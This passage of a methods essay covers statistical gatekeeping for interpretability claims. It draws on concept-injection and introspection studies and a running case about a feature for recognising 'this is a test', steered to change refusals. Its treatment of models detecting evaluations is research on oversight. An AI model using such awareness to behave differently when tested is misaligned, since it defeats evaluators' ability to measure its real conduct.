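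The way the concepts were selected also narrows the claim. Zou and colleagues screened the models' English vocabulary, kept the 3,000 words whose vectors the model located best, tested those again, and kept the top 300. They used 100 of these for the final test, with new lists of words. This is a sound way to study how localization works when it succeeds, and the new lists prevent the most obvious kind of overfitting. But the 54%, 44% and 66% apply to concepts chosen because the model locates them well, so they are not estimates for an ordinary concept, or for a particular one like "this is a test".

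The same selection weakens Zou and colleagues' reply to Singh and colleagues. They injected random directions of the same length, and the models located these only 0–7% of the time. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what researchers inject, not just to a disturbance. However, they compared the most easily located concepts with unscreened random directions, and they had chosen the layer and strength to suit concepts. A fairer control would use unscreened concepts or put the random directions through the same screening.

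Results from another model suggest the opposite. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's representation of one of nine sentences, using concept vectors in half of the trials and random directions in the other half. The model identified the right sentence in 89.6% of all trials, so even if it was always right with concept vectors, it was right at least 79% of the time with random directions. Their task altered whole sentences and had no "none" option, which may explain the difference. A model may represent where a random disturbance is but not report it unless it has to choose.

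Rubin and colleagues also found that the information needed to locate an injection is easy to read from the activations. A linear probe identified the altered sentence's position with 37.2% accuracy before the network had any training, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. After a small part of training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance, so the model has to learn to report the location. Because the information is so accessible, success at this task is weak evidence that a model can report more complicated things about its processing.

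### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads. One group, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a position at all. These heads are unrelated to the statistical gates in a testing plan. Macar and colleagues' "gate features" are different from both. They are features in Gemma's MLP layers that promote the answer "No" until an injection suppresses them.

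To find the gate heads, Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of middle-layer heads between clean and injected runs. They selected sets of 32 heads, 3–4% of each model's total. Copying the outputs from an injected run into a clean one made the model report positions more often, and copying in the other direction suppressed the reports.

The other group consists of one or two router heads in a later layer, which help determine the position the model names. The researchers then gave the gate heads their outputs for one altered word and the router heads their outputs for a different one. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3–5%. But giving the router heads a location did not fully restore reports when the gate heads had their clean values.

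This is good evidence of grounding, because changing internal components changed the report while the text stayed the same. Zou and colleagues also take it as indirect support for metacognitive representation, since the model does not translate a disturbance directly into a label. That inference is weaker, because a simple alarm with a separate locator would have the same two parts.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

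Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. They measured the probability that the model would answer yes. Because the vector was no longer active, any effect had to come from what the model had stored about the first turn.

By default, the self-report barely depended on the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities, showed that "yes" came close to 100% after an injection around layers 58–62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. A failed report gate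 can therefore mean that information was present but did not reach the output.

The model's activations also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The mutual information between injected and predicted concepts was 1.66 bits, where 0 means no relation and 3.17 means a perfect match. The injection is therefore unlikely to have acted only as noise. But Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept can persist in the activations without the model recognizing it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and say they have not established metacognitive monitoring.

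Results also depended heavily on the prompt. Across 24 combinations of question wording and background document, average accuracy on injected and clean trials ranged from about chance to 84%. The best combination paired a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" with a page of filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Differences in prompts may explain some disagreements between studies. Singh and colleagues found almost no detection in Qwen2.5-72B, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found 79–94% accuracy in the same model when they asked the direct question with any of their documents.

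The team should therefore settle the prompt before the test, along with the layer and the strength of the push.

### How many clean trials are enough

Researchers often describe zero false reports as a false-report rate of 0%. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false report in *n* independent clean trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 0.05 level is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

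*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean trials with no false report | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 clean trials for Qwen, so its true false-report rate could be nearly 10%. This uncertainty hardly matters at layer 30, where the model reported 53.9% of injections. At layer 80 it reported only 3.6%, which could be lower than its false-report rate. Zou and colleagues also appear to have used 30 clean prompts for each label setting. A score of 97% would then mean one false report in 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

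Repeating one prompt also provides little evidence about others. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, adding a poetic document to the direct question raised the probability of "yes" on clean trials to 47%. The clean trials in the running case should therefore use many different ordinary requests, each followed by the exact question the team will use in the main test.

*R* compares two kinds of push, so it does not replace this check. If the model answers yes to 70% of requests with the feature raised and 50% with a random push, *R* is 20 points, but the model's answers may still be useless on ordinary requests. The team can also require a clean rate below 5%. Passing takes at least 59 clean trials with no false report, or 93 if the team allows one. The report gate then requires passing both this test and the test of *R*, each at the full alpha.

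### From injected states to natural ones

Everything so far concerns states that researchers put into a model. That isn't enough for the running case, where the team wants to claim that the model can report the feature when a real test activates it. Lindsey warns that injection puts models in an unnatural setting and that it is unclear how the results carry over outside it.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When they also injected "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, Claude more often said it had meant to say the word. Its answer to a fairly natural question therefore depended on its earlier activations, although the researchers still had to alter those activations to show this.

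In studies of natural states, the prompt can reveal the answer. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. A classifier given only the input words, before the model had processed them in context, did as well as the model. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. The original result is therefore not evidence that the model read its activations.

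Other results on natural states are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared what 21 open models said about language with the probabilities they assigned to sentences, and concluded that the models fail to introspect about this knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would respond), but that this ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

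Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that models never observe their internal states during normal training, so they have little chance to learn to report them. With special training, models learned to answer questions such as which of a layer's specialized subnetworks was most active on a given word. These questions are about states that occur naturally, and their answers can be checked but are not revealed by the text. A team could train its model similarly, but the team's claim would then be about the retrained model.

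The team can test the natural state without retraining by removing it. They take real safety-test questions on which the feature is active, ask "Is this a test?", and lower the feature to its average on ordinary requests. Let *N* be the share of "yes" answers with a random push of equal size minus the share with the feature lowered. The null hypothesis is *N* ≤ 10 percentage points. The team should lower the feature only on the request's tokens, so that the intervention doesn't act directly on the answer.

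Suppose *R* is 30 points, but the model answers yes on 60% of real tests with the random push and 56% with the feature lowered, so *N* is only 4 points. Raising the feature can make the model answer that it is being tested, but its answers on real tests seem to come mostly from something else, such as the wording. A backup pathway could also hide a real dependence on the feature. The team can report the effect of raising the feature, but it has not shown that the model reports the feature in ordinary use.

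If both *R* and *N* pass, the answers depend on the feature in both directions, but they may still be inaccurate. A feature that only roughly tracks tests will produce equally rough reports, so the team also needs to measure how often the model's unaltered answers match the feature's level on new prompts in both formats.

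## Sample size, fresh data and early stopping

A multi-stage claim can fail even when every stage is true if the team collects too little data. Gatekeeping makes this more likely because missing a real effect at one stage also blocks the tests of all later stages.

### How power falls along the chain

If all three claims in a chain are true, three independent tests with 80% power each will all pass only 51% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the team needs a power of 0.8^(1/3), or about 93%, at each gate.

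For a normally distributed test statistic, the required sample size is proportional to

(*z*_α + *z*_power)²,

where the *z*-values are the points on the normal curve that correspond to alpha and to the power. In a standard two-sided test at 0.05, *z*_α is 1.96. Going from 80% to 93% power raises *z*_power from 0.84 to 1.46, which multiplies the sample size by 1.49. Each gate therefore needs about half as many trials again. The running case uses one-sided tests, with a *z*_α of 1.645, and the increase is 56%.

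The running case also has eight tests across its three gates. The existence gate requires the feature to exceed 0.70 in two formats and to beat randomized networks. The causal gate requires a large enough *D* and two limits on damage, and the report gate requires a large enough *R* and few false reports on clean trials. If the eight tests were independent and each had 80% power, they would all pass only 17% of the time. The table shows what the team needs for an 80% chance of completing the plan, compared with a single one-sided test at 0.05.

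| Plan | Power needed per test | Sample size per test |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 1 |
| Two tests | 89% | 1.4 times |
| Three tests | 93% | 1.6 times |
| Eight tests | 97% | 2.1 times |
| Three tests, each at 0.0125 because four features share alpha | 93% | 2.2 times |

Because of this loss of power, the FDA advises companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two primary endpoints, unless the endpoints are clinically very important. A team should likewise ask whether each extra requirement rules out an error that could realistically happen.

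The gates do not all need the same power. Reading a feature's activation takes one pass through the model, while a steering trial takes two full responses, both of which must be scored. In a three-test chain, the team could run the existence gate at 99% power, which takes two and a half times the basic sample. The other two gates would then need only 90% power each, which takes 38% more data than the basic sample.

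Dependence between the tests changes these figures. If the three test statistics have pairwise correlations of 0.5, a chain of three gates with 80% power each has 61% power instead of 51%. The chain's power would be 80% if the tests were perfectly correlated and only 40% if their failures never coincided. Tests that share prompts may well be positively correlated, but the team rarely knows by how much before the study, so assuming independence is safer for planning.

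### Choosing an effect to plan for

The team also has to decide how large an effect it expects. Suppose it gives each borderline request to the model twice, once with the feature raised and once with a random push. It expects the model to refuse 17% of requests only with the feature raised and 5% only with the random push, so *D* is 12 points. The difference in refusals for a single request then has a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.45, and the number of requests is

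*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_power)² × SD² / (*D* − 0.05)².

This gives about 260 requests for 80% power and 405 for 93%. The denominator uses the distance of *D* from the 5-point threshold, not from zero. If *D* is really 8 points and the standard deviation is the same, 93% power takes about 2,200 requests. If *D* is exactly 5 points, the test passes no more than 5% of the time at any sample size.

*Externalise the Memory* (2026), a preregistered study of whether an AI agent's experience can be stored in its weights, had too few trials to reliably detect the smallest effect its plan would accept. The plan required the agent's success rate to rise by at least 10 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.020, in a comparison with 100 trials per arm. At a success rate of about 25%, only a difference of at least 14.2 points could reach that p-value, so the study had about a one-in-four chance of detecting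 a true effect of 10 points. The researchers disclosed the flaw and withdrew their claim that memory transfers to the weights, but did not claim to have shown that it doesn't.

A larger sample would have solved only part of the problem. When the true effect is 10 points, the estimate falls below 10 about half the time, so a rule that requires an observed increase of 10 points has at most about 50% power for that effect, however large the sample. A team should set the threshold at the smallest effect worth claiming and plan its sample around a larger effect it has reason to expect.

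### What counts as one observation

A sample of 405 requests given to one chat model supports a claim about that model. A claim about chat models in general, or about a training method, needs a sample of models, and each model counts as one observation no matter how many prompts it answers.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) used a sample of training seeds and a sample of test items. It studied rules that small language models learn early in training and later lose, and tried to preserve one by adding examples of it to the training data. When the researchers concentrated the examples before the point of collapse, none of the three training seeds showed a valid recovery. They also checked their main verdicts on 864 new test items, whose sentence frames did not appear in the added examples, to rule out an effect of the templates. The items measure each model's behavior fairly precisely, but the three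 seeds are much weaker evidence about other training runs. With no recoveries in three attempts, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 63%.

If the causal link passes its test in every model a team tries, five models are enough to reject the null hypothesis that the link holds in at most half of such models. Rejecting the null hypothesis that it holds in at most 90% takes 29 models without a failure. Few teams can train or obtain that many large models, so most should limit the claim to the models they tested.

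Prompts can also be worth less than their number suggests. Suppose the team writes 20 templates for borderline requests and fills each with 20 different topics, making 400 prompts. Prompts from the same template tend to get similar results. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *r*, which is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all give the same result. With *m* prompts per template, the effective sample size is

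*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 400 prompts carry as much information as 83 independent ones. For a true *D* of 12 points, the power of the causal test falls from about 93% to about 41%.

Ignoring the clustering is worse than having low power. If the team treats the 400 prompts as independent, it underestimates the uncertainty in *D* by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2, and the chance of a false rejection at this gate rises from 5% to about 23%. Gatekeeping procedures can't repair this, because they all assume that the p-values are valid.

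Adding topics to the same templates helps very little. Even with unlimited topics, 20 templates with an *r* of 0.2 give no more information than 20/0.2 = 100 independent prompts. The team needs more templates, ideally with one prompt each. If it has to reuse templates, it can average *D* within each one and test the 20 averages. In concept injection, repeated trials with the same concept also form a cluster, so 1,000 trials on ten concepts are still a small sample of concepts.

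### Which data the gates can share

The proof for fixed sequences holds under any dependence between tests, so the team may use the same prompts at several gates, as long as it fixed all the hypotheses beforehand. For example, it could ask "Is this a test?" after each borderline request and use one set of requests to test both the causal and the report links.

Sharing prompts between gates affects how to read the later results. *Conditional Inference for Secondary Outcomes Based on the Testing Result* (2025) points out that gatekeeping methods control the overall probability of an error, but not the probability given the result of the earlier test. Suppose the feature exists, the existence test has 50% power, and the causal null is true. Among studies that pass the existence gate, the share that go on to make a false causal claim can be as high as 0.05/0.50, or 10%, because samples that happen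 to pass the first gate may also be more likely to produce a false positive at the second. The rate over all studies is still at most 5%, and using separate prompts for each gate keeps it at most 5% among the studies that pass, too. New prompts cost little compared with recruiting new patients for a clinical trial, so separate sets are usually worth having.

Choosing a feature, layer or steering strength on the test data, however, makes the hypothesis depend on the results. This inflates the error at the gate where the choice is made and can also bias the test at another gate. For example, if refusals and "yes" answers tend to rise on the same requests, a team that picks the strength that raises refusals most has also partly selected for a high *R*.

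The usual protection is to divide the data into three sets.

| Set | What the team does with it | What it may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches for features, reads the prompts that activate them, tries labels | Everything |
| Calibration | Sets the steering strength and scoring rules, estimates the standard deviation and *r*, calculates the sample size | The procedure, but not the feature or its label |
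| Confirmation | Runs the gates in order | Nothing |

The team should split the data by template and source, not by individual prompt. If the same multiple-choice template appears in both the discovery and confirmation sets, a feature that tracks the template will pass on prompts that are new only in wording. Each confirmation set can be used for only one attempt. A team that fails, revises its feature and tries again on new prompts has another 5% chance of a false claim each time, or 23% over five attempts. It has to report the earlier attempts or divide alpha among the planned attempts in advance.

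*Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) used a locked evaluation of this kind in biology, for models that predict what happens when researchers reduce the activity of particular genes. Before seeing results, the researchers fixed four hypotheses along with their controls and pass criteria. One hypothesis concerned whether a model's frozen representation would transfer to new experiments. Its gate required the representation to be informative on data like its training data. If the representation failed this gate, the researchers could not report a near-zero correlation on the new experiments as a failure to transfer, because the representation might have held no useful information to begin with.

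Because the gate passed, the researchers could interpret the correlations on the two new experiments, −0.139 and −0.267, as a real failure. Some target genes appeared in both the old and new data, so the plan also included a second comparison without them. The result made this overlap an unlikely explanation for the failure. The team in the running case could likewise run a second comparison without any test questions that resemble its discovery prompts.

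### Predict–Intervene–Validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a three-stage pipeline that is the closest work on model internals to this design. In the Predict stage, researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and test it on models they have not examined. They must register the rule for judging the prediction before they generate the test data, which is stricter than setting aside existing data. In the Intervene stage, they alter the weights or hold activations fixed, using controls and changes of several sizes. In the Validate stage, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning any settings.

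Bugaud applied the pipeline to Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent neural network, and to dimensions of their internal state that do not vary with the input.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict | AUROC of 0.97 on 300 fresh models; at the registered cutoff, 97.8% of positive predictions were right and they caught 92.0% of true cases |
| Intervene | Altering the weights broke the proposed mechanism in 393 of 393 cases |
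| Validate | The claim held in 160 of 160 cases after a 12.5-fold increase in scale |

Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds. This makes the successes more convincing, because it shows that the thresholds could exclude plausible ideas.

The sample suits the claim, which is about a population of networks. The lower bound that a perfect score puts on the true success rate depends on the number of independent cases. If all 160 cases are independent, the true rate is at least 98.1% with 95% confidence. If they came from only 20 independent groups of near-identical cases, the lower bound would be about 86%. Bugaud's test for this stage uses a beta-binomial distribution, which can allow for clustered successes.

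Bugaud sensibly recommends a separate power analysis for each stage, but the team should start from the power it wants for the whole claim. The design is much easier to reuse with small networks. A team studying one large chat model cannot train 300 fresh copies, so it would have to use fresh prompts instead and make a narrower claim.

### Stopping after an early success

Suppose each borderline request gives the team both a refusal result and an answer to "Is this a test?". The team plans an interim analysis halfway through, with a properly adjusted threshold for the causal test. If the causal test passes at the interim, the team stops collecting data and tests the report link at 0.05. Otherwise, it collects the remaining data, repeats the causal test, and tests the report link at 0.05 if the causal test passes. The plan looks safe because it tests the report link only once.

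Hung and Wang found in 2007 that such a plan can exceed its error rate, as Glimm recounts in *Multiple investigations in clinical trials* (2013). The team tests the report link at a time that depends on the causal result. If refusals and "yes" answers tend to rise on the same requests, the causal test is more likely to pass early in samples where *R* also happens to be high. The team then stops while *R* is high by chance, and in other samples it gets another chance at the end. The proof for fixed sequences no longer applies because it assumes a valid p-value for the report test, and a p-value is not valid when its timing depends on a related result.

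Glimm gives an upper limit for the error when there are two possible stopping points and the statistics are normal:

1 − Φ_ρ(*u*₁, *u*₂), with ρ = √*t*.

Here *t* is the share of the report data available at the interim, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the thresholds for the report statistic at the two points, and Φ_ρ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation ρ are below *u*₁ and *u*₂ respectively. With *t* = 0.5 and both thresholds at 1.645 (a one-sided 0.05), the limit is about 8.0%.

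If refusals and answers were unrelated, this plan would keep the error rate to 5%, because the stopping time would carry no information about *R*. But if the team passes the causal gate at the interim, fails the report test, and collects more data to try again, it looks at the report result twice. The error rate can then approach 8%, even if refusals and answers are unrelated.

Language model researchers can collect the report data on new requests after a claim passes the causal gate. If they fix the size of the new sample, stopping early at the causal gate does not influence the report test. Clinical trials usually lack this option because they measure all the outcomes on the same patients.

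If the gates share data, each gate needs thresholds that account for every look at the data. An alpha-spending function specifies how much alpha a test uses at each look. The table gives one-sided p-value thresholds for two common spending functions when the interim analysis comes halfway through the data.

| Method | Interim | Final | Chance of a false rejection at either look |
|---|---|---|---|
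| No adjustment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Pocock | 0.030 | 0.030 | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.009 | 0.047 | 5% |

The two gates can use different methods. If the study stops as soon as the upstream test passes, Glimm recommends a method like Pocock's for the downstream test, because the interim may be the only time that test is run. If the study continues until both tests pass, using similar methods for both usually works better. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) likewise allows either the same function for both endpoints or one that gives the secondary endpoint more alpha at the interim.

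The approach extends to plans with many features. *Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis* (2026) proves that closed testing keeps its familywise guarantee for any number of hypotheses and looks, as long as the test of each joint hypothesis has a total error of at most alpha over all looks. The proof uses the same reasoning as ordinary closed testing.

### E-values

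Alpha-spending requires the team to plan when to look at the data, but with e-values it can check the results after every request. An e-value is a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null is true. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it reaches 20 if the null is true is at most 1/20, so a team that rejects the null at 20 or above has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Unlike with p-values, larger e-values are stronger evidence.

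The gambler's capital in Asiaee's betting method is an e-value that the team updates as data arrive. For the causal link, suppose the team uses a stake of 0.65, chosen on the calibration set. The e-value starts at 1, and each request multiplies it by one of three numbers:

- 1.31 if the model refuses only with the feature raised
- 0.98 if it responds the same way both times
- 0.66 if it refuses only with the random push

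If *D* is exactly 5 points, these multipliers average 1, so the capital does not grow on average. If *D* is 12 points and the percentages are those assumed earlier, the e-value takes about 250 requests on average to reach 20.

An e-process is a running e-value whose average under the null is at most 1 at any stopping time the team chooses. Under the null, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This closes the gap that Hung and Wang found. Suppose the team keeps one e-process for each link and claims a link only when its e-process has reached 20 and the upstream links have passed. The team can then make a false claim only if the e-process for the first true null in the chain reaches 20. The chance of this is at most 5%, regardless of the results at the other gates and when the team stops.

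Hartog and Lei prove this kind of guarantee for closed testing in general. For a fixed alpha, the team may use the highest value an adjusted e-process has reached so far. But the proof requires each e-process to be valid given the data for all the hypotheses, not just its own. In practice, the team should draw requests at random and score the refusal and the answer together. The guarantee would fail if the team saw the refusal before deciding whether to count the answer.

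This flexibility reduces power when the sample size is fixed. With 405 requests, the e-value in the example would reach 20 about 84% of the time, whereas the ordinary test has 93% power. Matching that power would require a maximum of about 570 requests, though most studies would stop well before then. Hartog and Lei warn that the best available e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values in fixed-sample studies. E-values therefore make most sense when responses are expensive and the team intends to stop early. If the team can afford the full sample and is willing to wait for it, the ordinary test is better.

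E-values are also easy to combine across features, because the average of several e-values is an e-value even when they depend on one another. Suppose features A and B have existence e-values of 30 and 12. Their average is 21, which is above the threshold of 20, so the team can reject the joint hypothesis that neither feature exists. If the team instead converted them to p-values of 1/30 and 1/12 and used Bonferroni, at least one feature would need an e-value of 40 or more. Each feature still has to pass its own test, and only A does.

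The step-by-step shortcut for graphs does not work with e-values. Hartog and Lei provide fast algorithms for graphs without loops, but the graph for features A to D has loops, because each completed chain passes its alpha back to the other features. A team using e-values would have to either check all 4,095 joint hypotheses, which a computer can do easily, or rank the features so that alpha passes only from higher-ranked features to lower-ranked ones.

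## What gatekeeping costs exploration and how to reduce the cost

Gatekeeping restricts what a team may claim, but the team can still run any experiment. If its existence test fails, for example, it can still steer the model and record what happens. But a strict plan also determines where researchers spend their time and computing, which can slow the search for new phenomena.

### Where the costs arise

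The most direct drawback of gatekeeping is that true effects go untested. If all three links in the running case hold and each test has 80% power, the team never reaches the causal test in 20% of studies or the report test in 36%. The FDA warns that important hypotheses far down a hierarchy might never get tested, as happened with deaths from any cause in SELECT. This is a loss only when the later claim could stand alone.

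A plan can also commit researchers to hypotheses before they understand the phenomenon. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content*, studied whether small code-writing models do better on a second attempt when the prompt describes their earlier errors. One control was a placebo prompt with the same layout but no information about the errors. In a pilot, İşcan found that the placebo was also missing the programming task, so almost any prompt would have beaten it. The pilot also showed that a baseline could solve four of ten problems that had seemed beyond the model. İşcan repaired the control and changed the set of problems before the main run. If the plan had left no room for a pilot, the main run would have used a placebo comparison that couldn't show whether describing the errors helped.

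Confirmation also uses computing that could have gone to new ideas. The causal test in the running case needs about 405 requests. Comparing the feature with 99 random directions and ten other features takes 110 responses per request, or 44,550 in total. With the same computing, the team could take a quick look at about 445 features, using 100 responses each. But gates also save computing, because a team that fails an early gate can skip later tests that need many more responses.

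The least visible drawback of gatekeeping is that it pushes teams to choose an easy first gate. The FDA says that when a trial's most important endpoint is too rare to test well, companies generally make a better-powered endpoint primary. This does little harm if the easier endpoint matters in its own right. In a chain, however, every later claim depends on the first gate. Suppose the feature's true AUROC is 0.75. Showing that it exceeds 0.70 takes roughly 25 times as many prompts as showing that it exceeds 0.50, because the margin is a fifth as large. A team will be tempted to use the lower threshold, even though a feature that barely beats guessing cannot support the label "this is a test".

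### The argument that no correction is needed

Some researchers think the statistical part of this discipline is a mistake. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman with the clearest statement of that view. His paper *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) argues that every correction that reduces false positives also makes researchers miss more real effects. Rothman also argued that routine correction makes sense only if chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. He called this assumption the "universal null hypothesis" and said it contradicts the premise of empirical science that nature follows regular laws.

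The argument is attractive for model internals because training shapes a network's activations, so they are not random numbers, and following a wrong lead usually takes only some more computing. The table shows what happens when ten candidate features are real and each test has 80% power at a significance level of 0.05.

| Candidates | Passing at 0.05 without correction | Passing with Bonferroni |
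|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 real, 4.5 false | 2.1 real, 0.05 false |
| 5,000 | 8 real, 249.5 false | 0.4 real, 0.05 false |

Rothman's policy is clearly better for finding leads when there are 100 candidates. With 5,000, only 3% of the leads are real, so following them all up would be wasteful. The policy's usefulness therefore depends on how plausible the candidates are before testing.

Rothman's point about the universal null is weaker. Frane replies that Bonferroni and similar methods control the familywise error rate even if only some of the nulls are true. Correction is still needed in that case. If a team tests 20 independent features and five are real, the chance of at least one false claim without correction is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, compared with 64% if none are real. The nulls in the running case can also be true in a lawful world, because a feature can have a perfectly regular effect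 on refusals that is smaller than 5 percentage points.

Rothman's critics and supporters often have different uses of the results in mind. The FDA's exemption for exploratory endpoints also suits a team that describes its results as leads and draws no conclusions from them. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (2026) documents that the published advice on when to correct is contradictory beyond a few basic settings.

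In open-ended exploration, correcting for multiple comparisons may not be possible. *Why reporting requires more than findings* (2026) points out that methods like Bonferroni assume a defined family of tests and a full report of every comparison. A researcher who has spent a month trying layers, prompts and labels usually can't say how many tests they ran. Dividing alpha by a guess would give false reassurance, so a plain account of what the researcher tried is more useful.

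### The argument for judging by tasks

Another objection is that a chain of claims is the wrong target. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and trying complicated ones only if those fail. In support, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, which is close to the running case. Simple steering was more effective there than complex methods.

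On this view, a team that wants to know how a model behaves when it does not recognize that it is being tested should steer the model and measure the result. Gates would delay the use of a helpful tool while the team decided how to label the direction.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to using interpretability tools while judging success by a chosen downstream metric. In the running case, suppose lowering the feature cuts refusals of borderline requests from 22% to 15%. If the feature represents being tested, 15% is the better estimate of how often the model will refuse in ordinary use. If it represents caution in general, the steered model is less cautious than the one people will actually use, so 15% is misleading. The score on the proxy task is the same in both cases, so whether to trust the 15% estimate depends on what the feature represents.

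The example illustrates Joshi and colleagues' reply that success on a task may not carry over to new conditions. Proxy tasks also need protection against selection, because a team that tries a useless method on ten independent tasks, testing each at the 0.05 level, has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success.

A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the opposite worry, that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, will be useful. This is as much a problem for preregistered gates as for proxy tasks. The post leaves room for curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit their exploration time and then validate what they find on a proxy task. This is close to the simplest way to keep gates from hindering exploration.

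### Explore freely, then confirm on new data

This remedy uses the split between discovery and confirmation data described earlier, with no correction during discovery. It is more efficient than it may seem. The table compares three ways to allocate 200 units of data to causal tests in the earlier example of 100 candidates, ten of them real. One unit is the amount of data that gives a test 80% power at the 0.05 level.

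| Plan | Real features confirmed, on average |
|---|---|
| Test all 100 features with 2 units each, using Bonferroni | 5.9 |
| Screen all 100 at 0.05 with 1 unit each, then spend 100 new units on the leads | 8.0 |
| Screen all 100 at 0.20 with 1 unit each, then spend 100 new units on the leads | 9.2 |

All three plans keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%, because the last two use Bonferroni on the leads. A screen at 0.05 produces about 12.5 leads, so each gets 8 units of new data and a threshold of 0.004. A screen at 0.20 is even better because it keeps 95% of the real features. It lets through 18 false leads instead of 4.5, but testing on the new data can still rule them out. Rothman's advice therefore works well for exploration when a strict confirmation follows.

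Concentrating on a few leads helps mainly with steering, where the model must generate separate responses for each feature. It saves little in existence tests, because one pass through the model gives the activation of every feature.

The error-rate guarantee covers only the confirmation results. The effect sizes from discovery are probably exaggerated because the team picked the largest ones.

### Promote each finding once

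New data protect a team only if the team does not keep collecting more until something passes. To prevent such repeated attempts, İşcan's study allows an exploratory finding to be promoted to a preregistered test at most once, with the hypothesis frozen and with new random seeds, new model outputs and a separate record. Results from the pilot and earlier analyses do not count toward the confirmation.

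A related rule is to count a closed gate as a result, reporting which preregistered check the finding failed instead of treating the run as abandoned. In the main prompt experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had four attempts at each of 40 difficult problems. It solved 10 problems when the prompt described its errors, 7 with the baseline and 12 with the placebo. The gain of three over the baseline was just enough to pass the first gate. The second gate required a lead of five over the placebo, but the model solved two fewer problems with the error descriptions than with the placebo. İşcan therefore did not use the hidden tests reserved for confirmation.

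The study also shows why researchers should delay promoting a promising result. A method that chose sampling settings adaptively seemed to improve the best score by 6.0 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.014. İşcan then noticed that the adaptive method had drawn 12 samples per problem and the fixed settings only 8. With 8 samples each, the gain was 2.2 points and the p-value was 0.20. New data alone would not have exposed this error, because the same unfair comparison would probably have favored the adaptive method again.

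Allowing only one attempt uses data well. Suppose a team can collect two units of data. If it made two attempts with one unit each, testing each at 0.025 to keep the total error at 5%, it would detect a real effect 91% of the time. If it made a single attempt with both units at 0.05, it would detect the effect 97% of the time. The main danger is promoting a finding before the team has enough data to test it properly. İşcan's main comparisons rested on only six to eight problems where the two methods differed, and İşcan rightly treats them as failures to confirm, not as evidence of no effect.

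The rule also doesn't limit how many different findings a research program may promote. If ten false findings are each promoted to their own independent study at 0.05, there is the same 40% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. İşcan checked for this by dividing 0.05 by roughly ten families of tests, which gave a threshold of 0.005. The program's one confirmed result, that the best sampling settings depend on the problem, had a p-value of 0.0001, well below that threshold.

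### False discovery rates on trees and graphs

A team with many chains may accept a few false claims to get more true ones. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts *m* p-values, finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest is at most *r*α/*m*, and rejects the null hypotheses for the *r* smallest. On its own, the procedure ignores the order of the links, so it could accept feature C's causal link without its existence link.

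Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*, extended the procedure to trees. The team applies Benjamini–Hochberg at level *q* to the top hypotheses, then to the group beneath each hypothesis it rejects, and repeats this down the tree. The guarantee depends on which discoveries the team counts. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) distinguishes the error rate over the whole tree, the rate at one level, and the rate among outer nodes, which are the furthest discoveries on each branch. For a chain, the outer node is the strongest claim the team makes about a feature.

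For outer nodes, *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) gives Yekutieli's limit as

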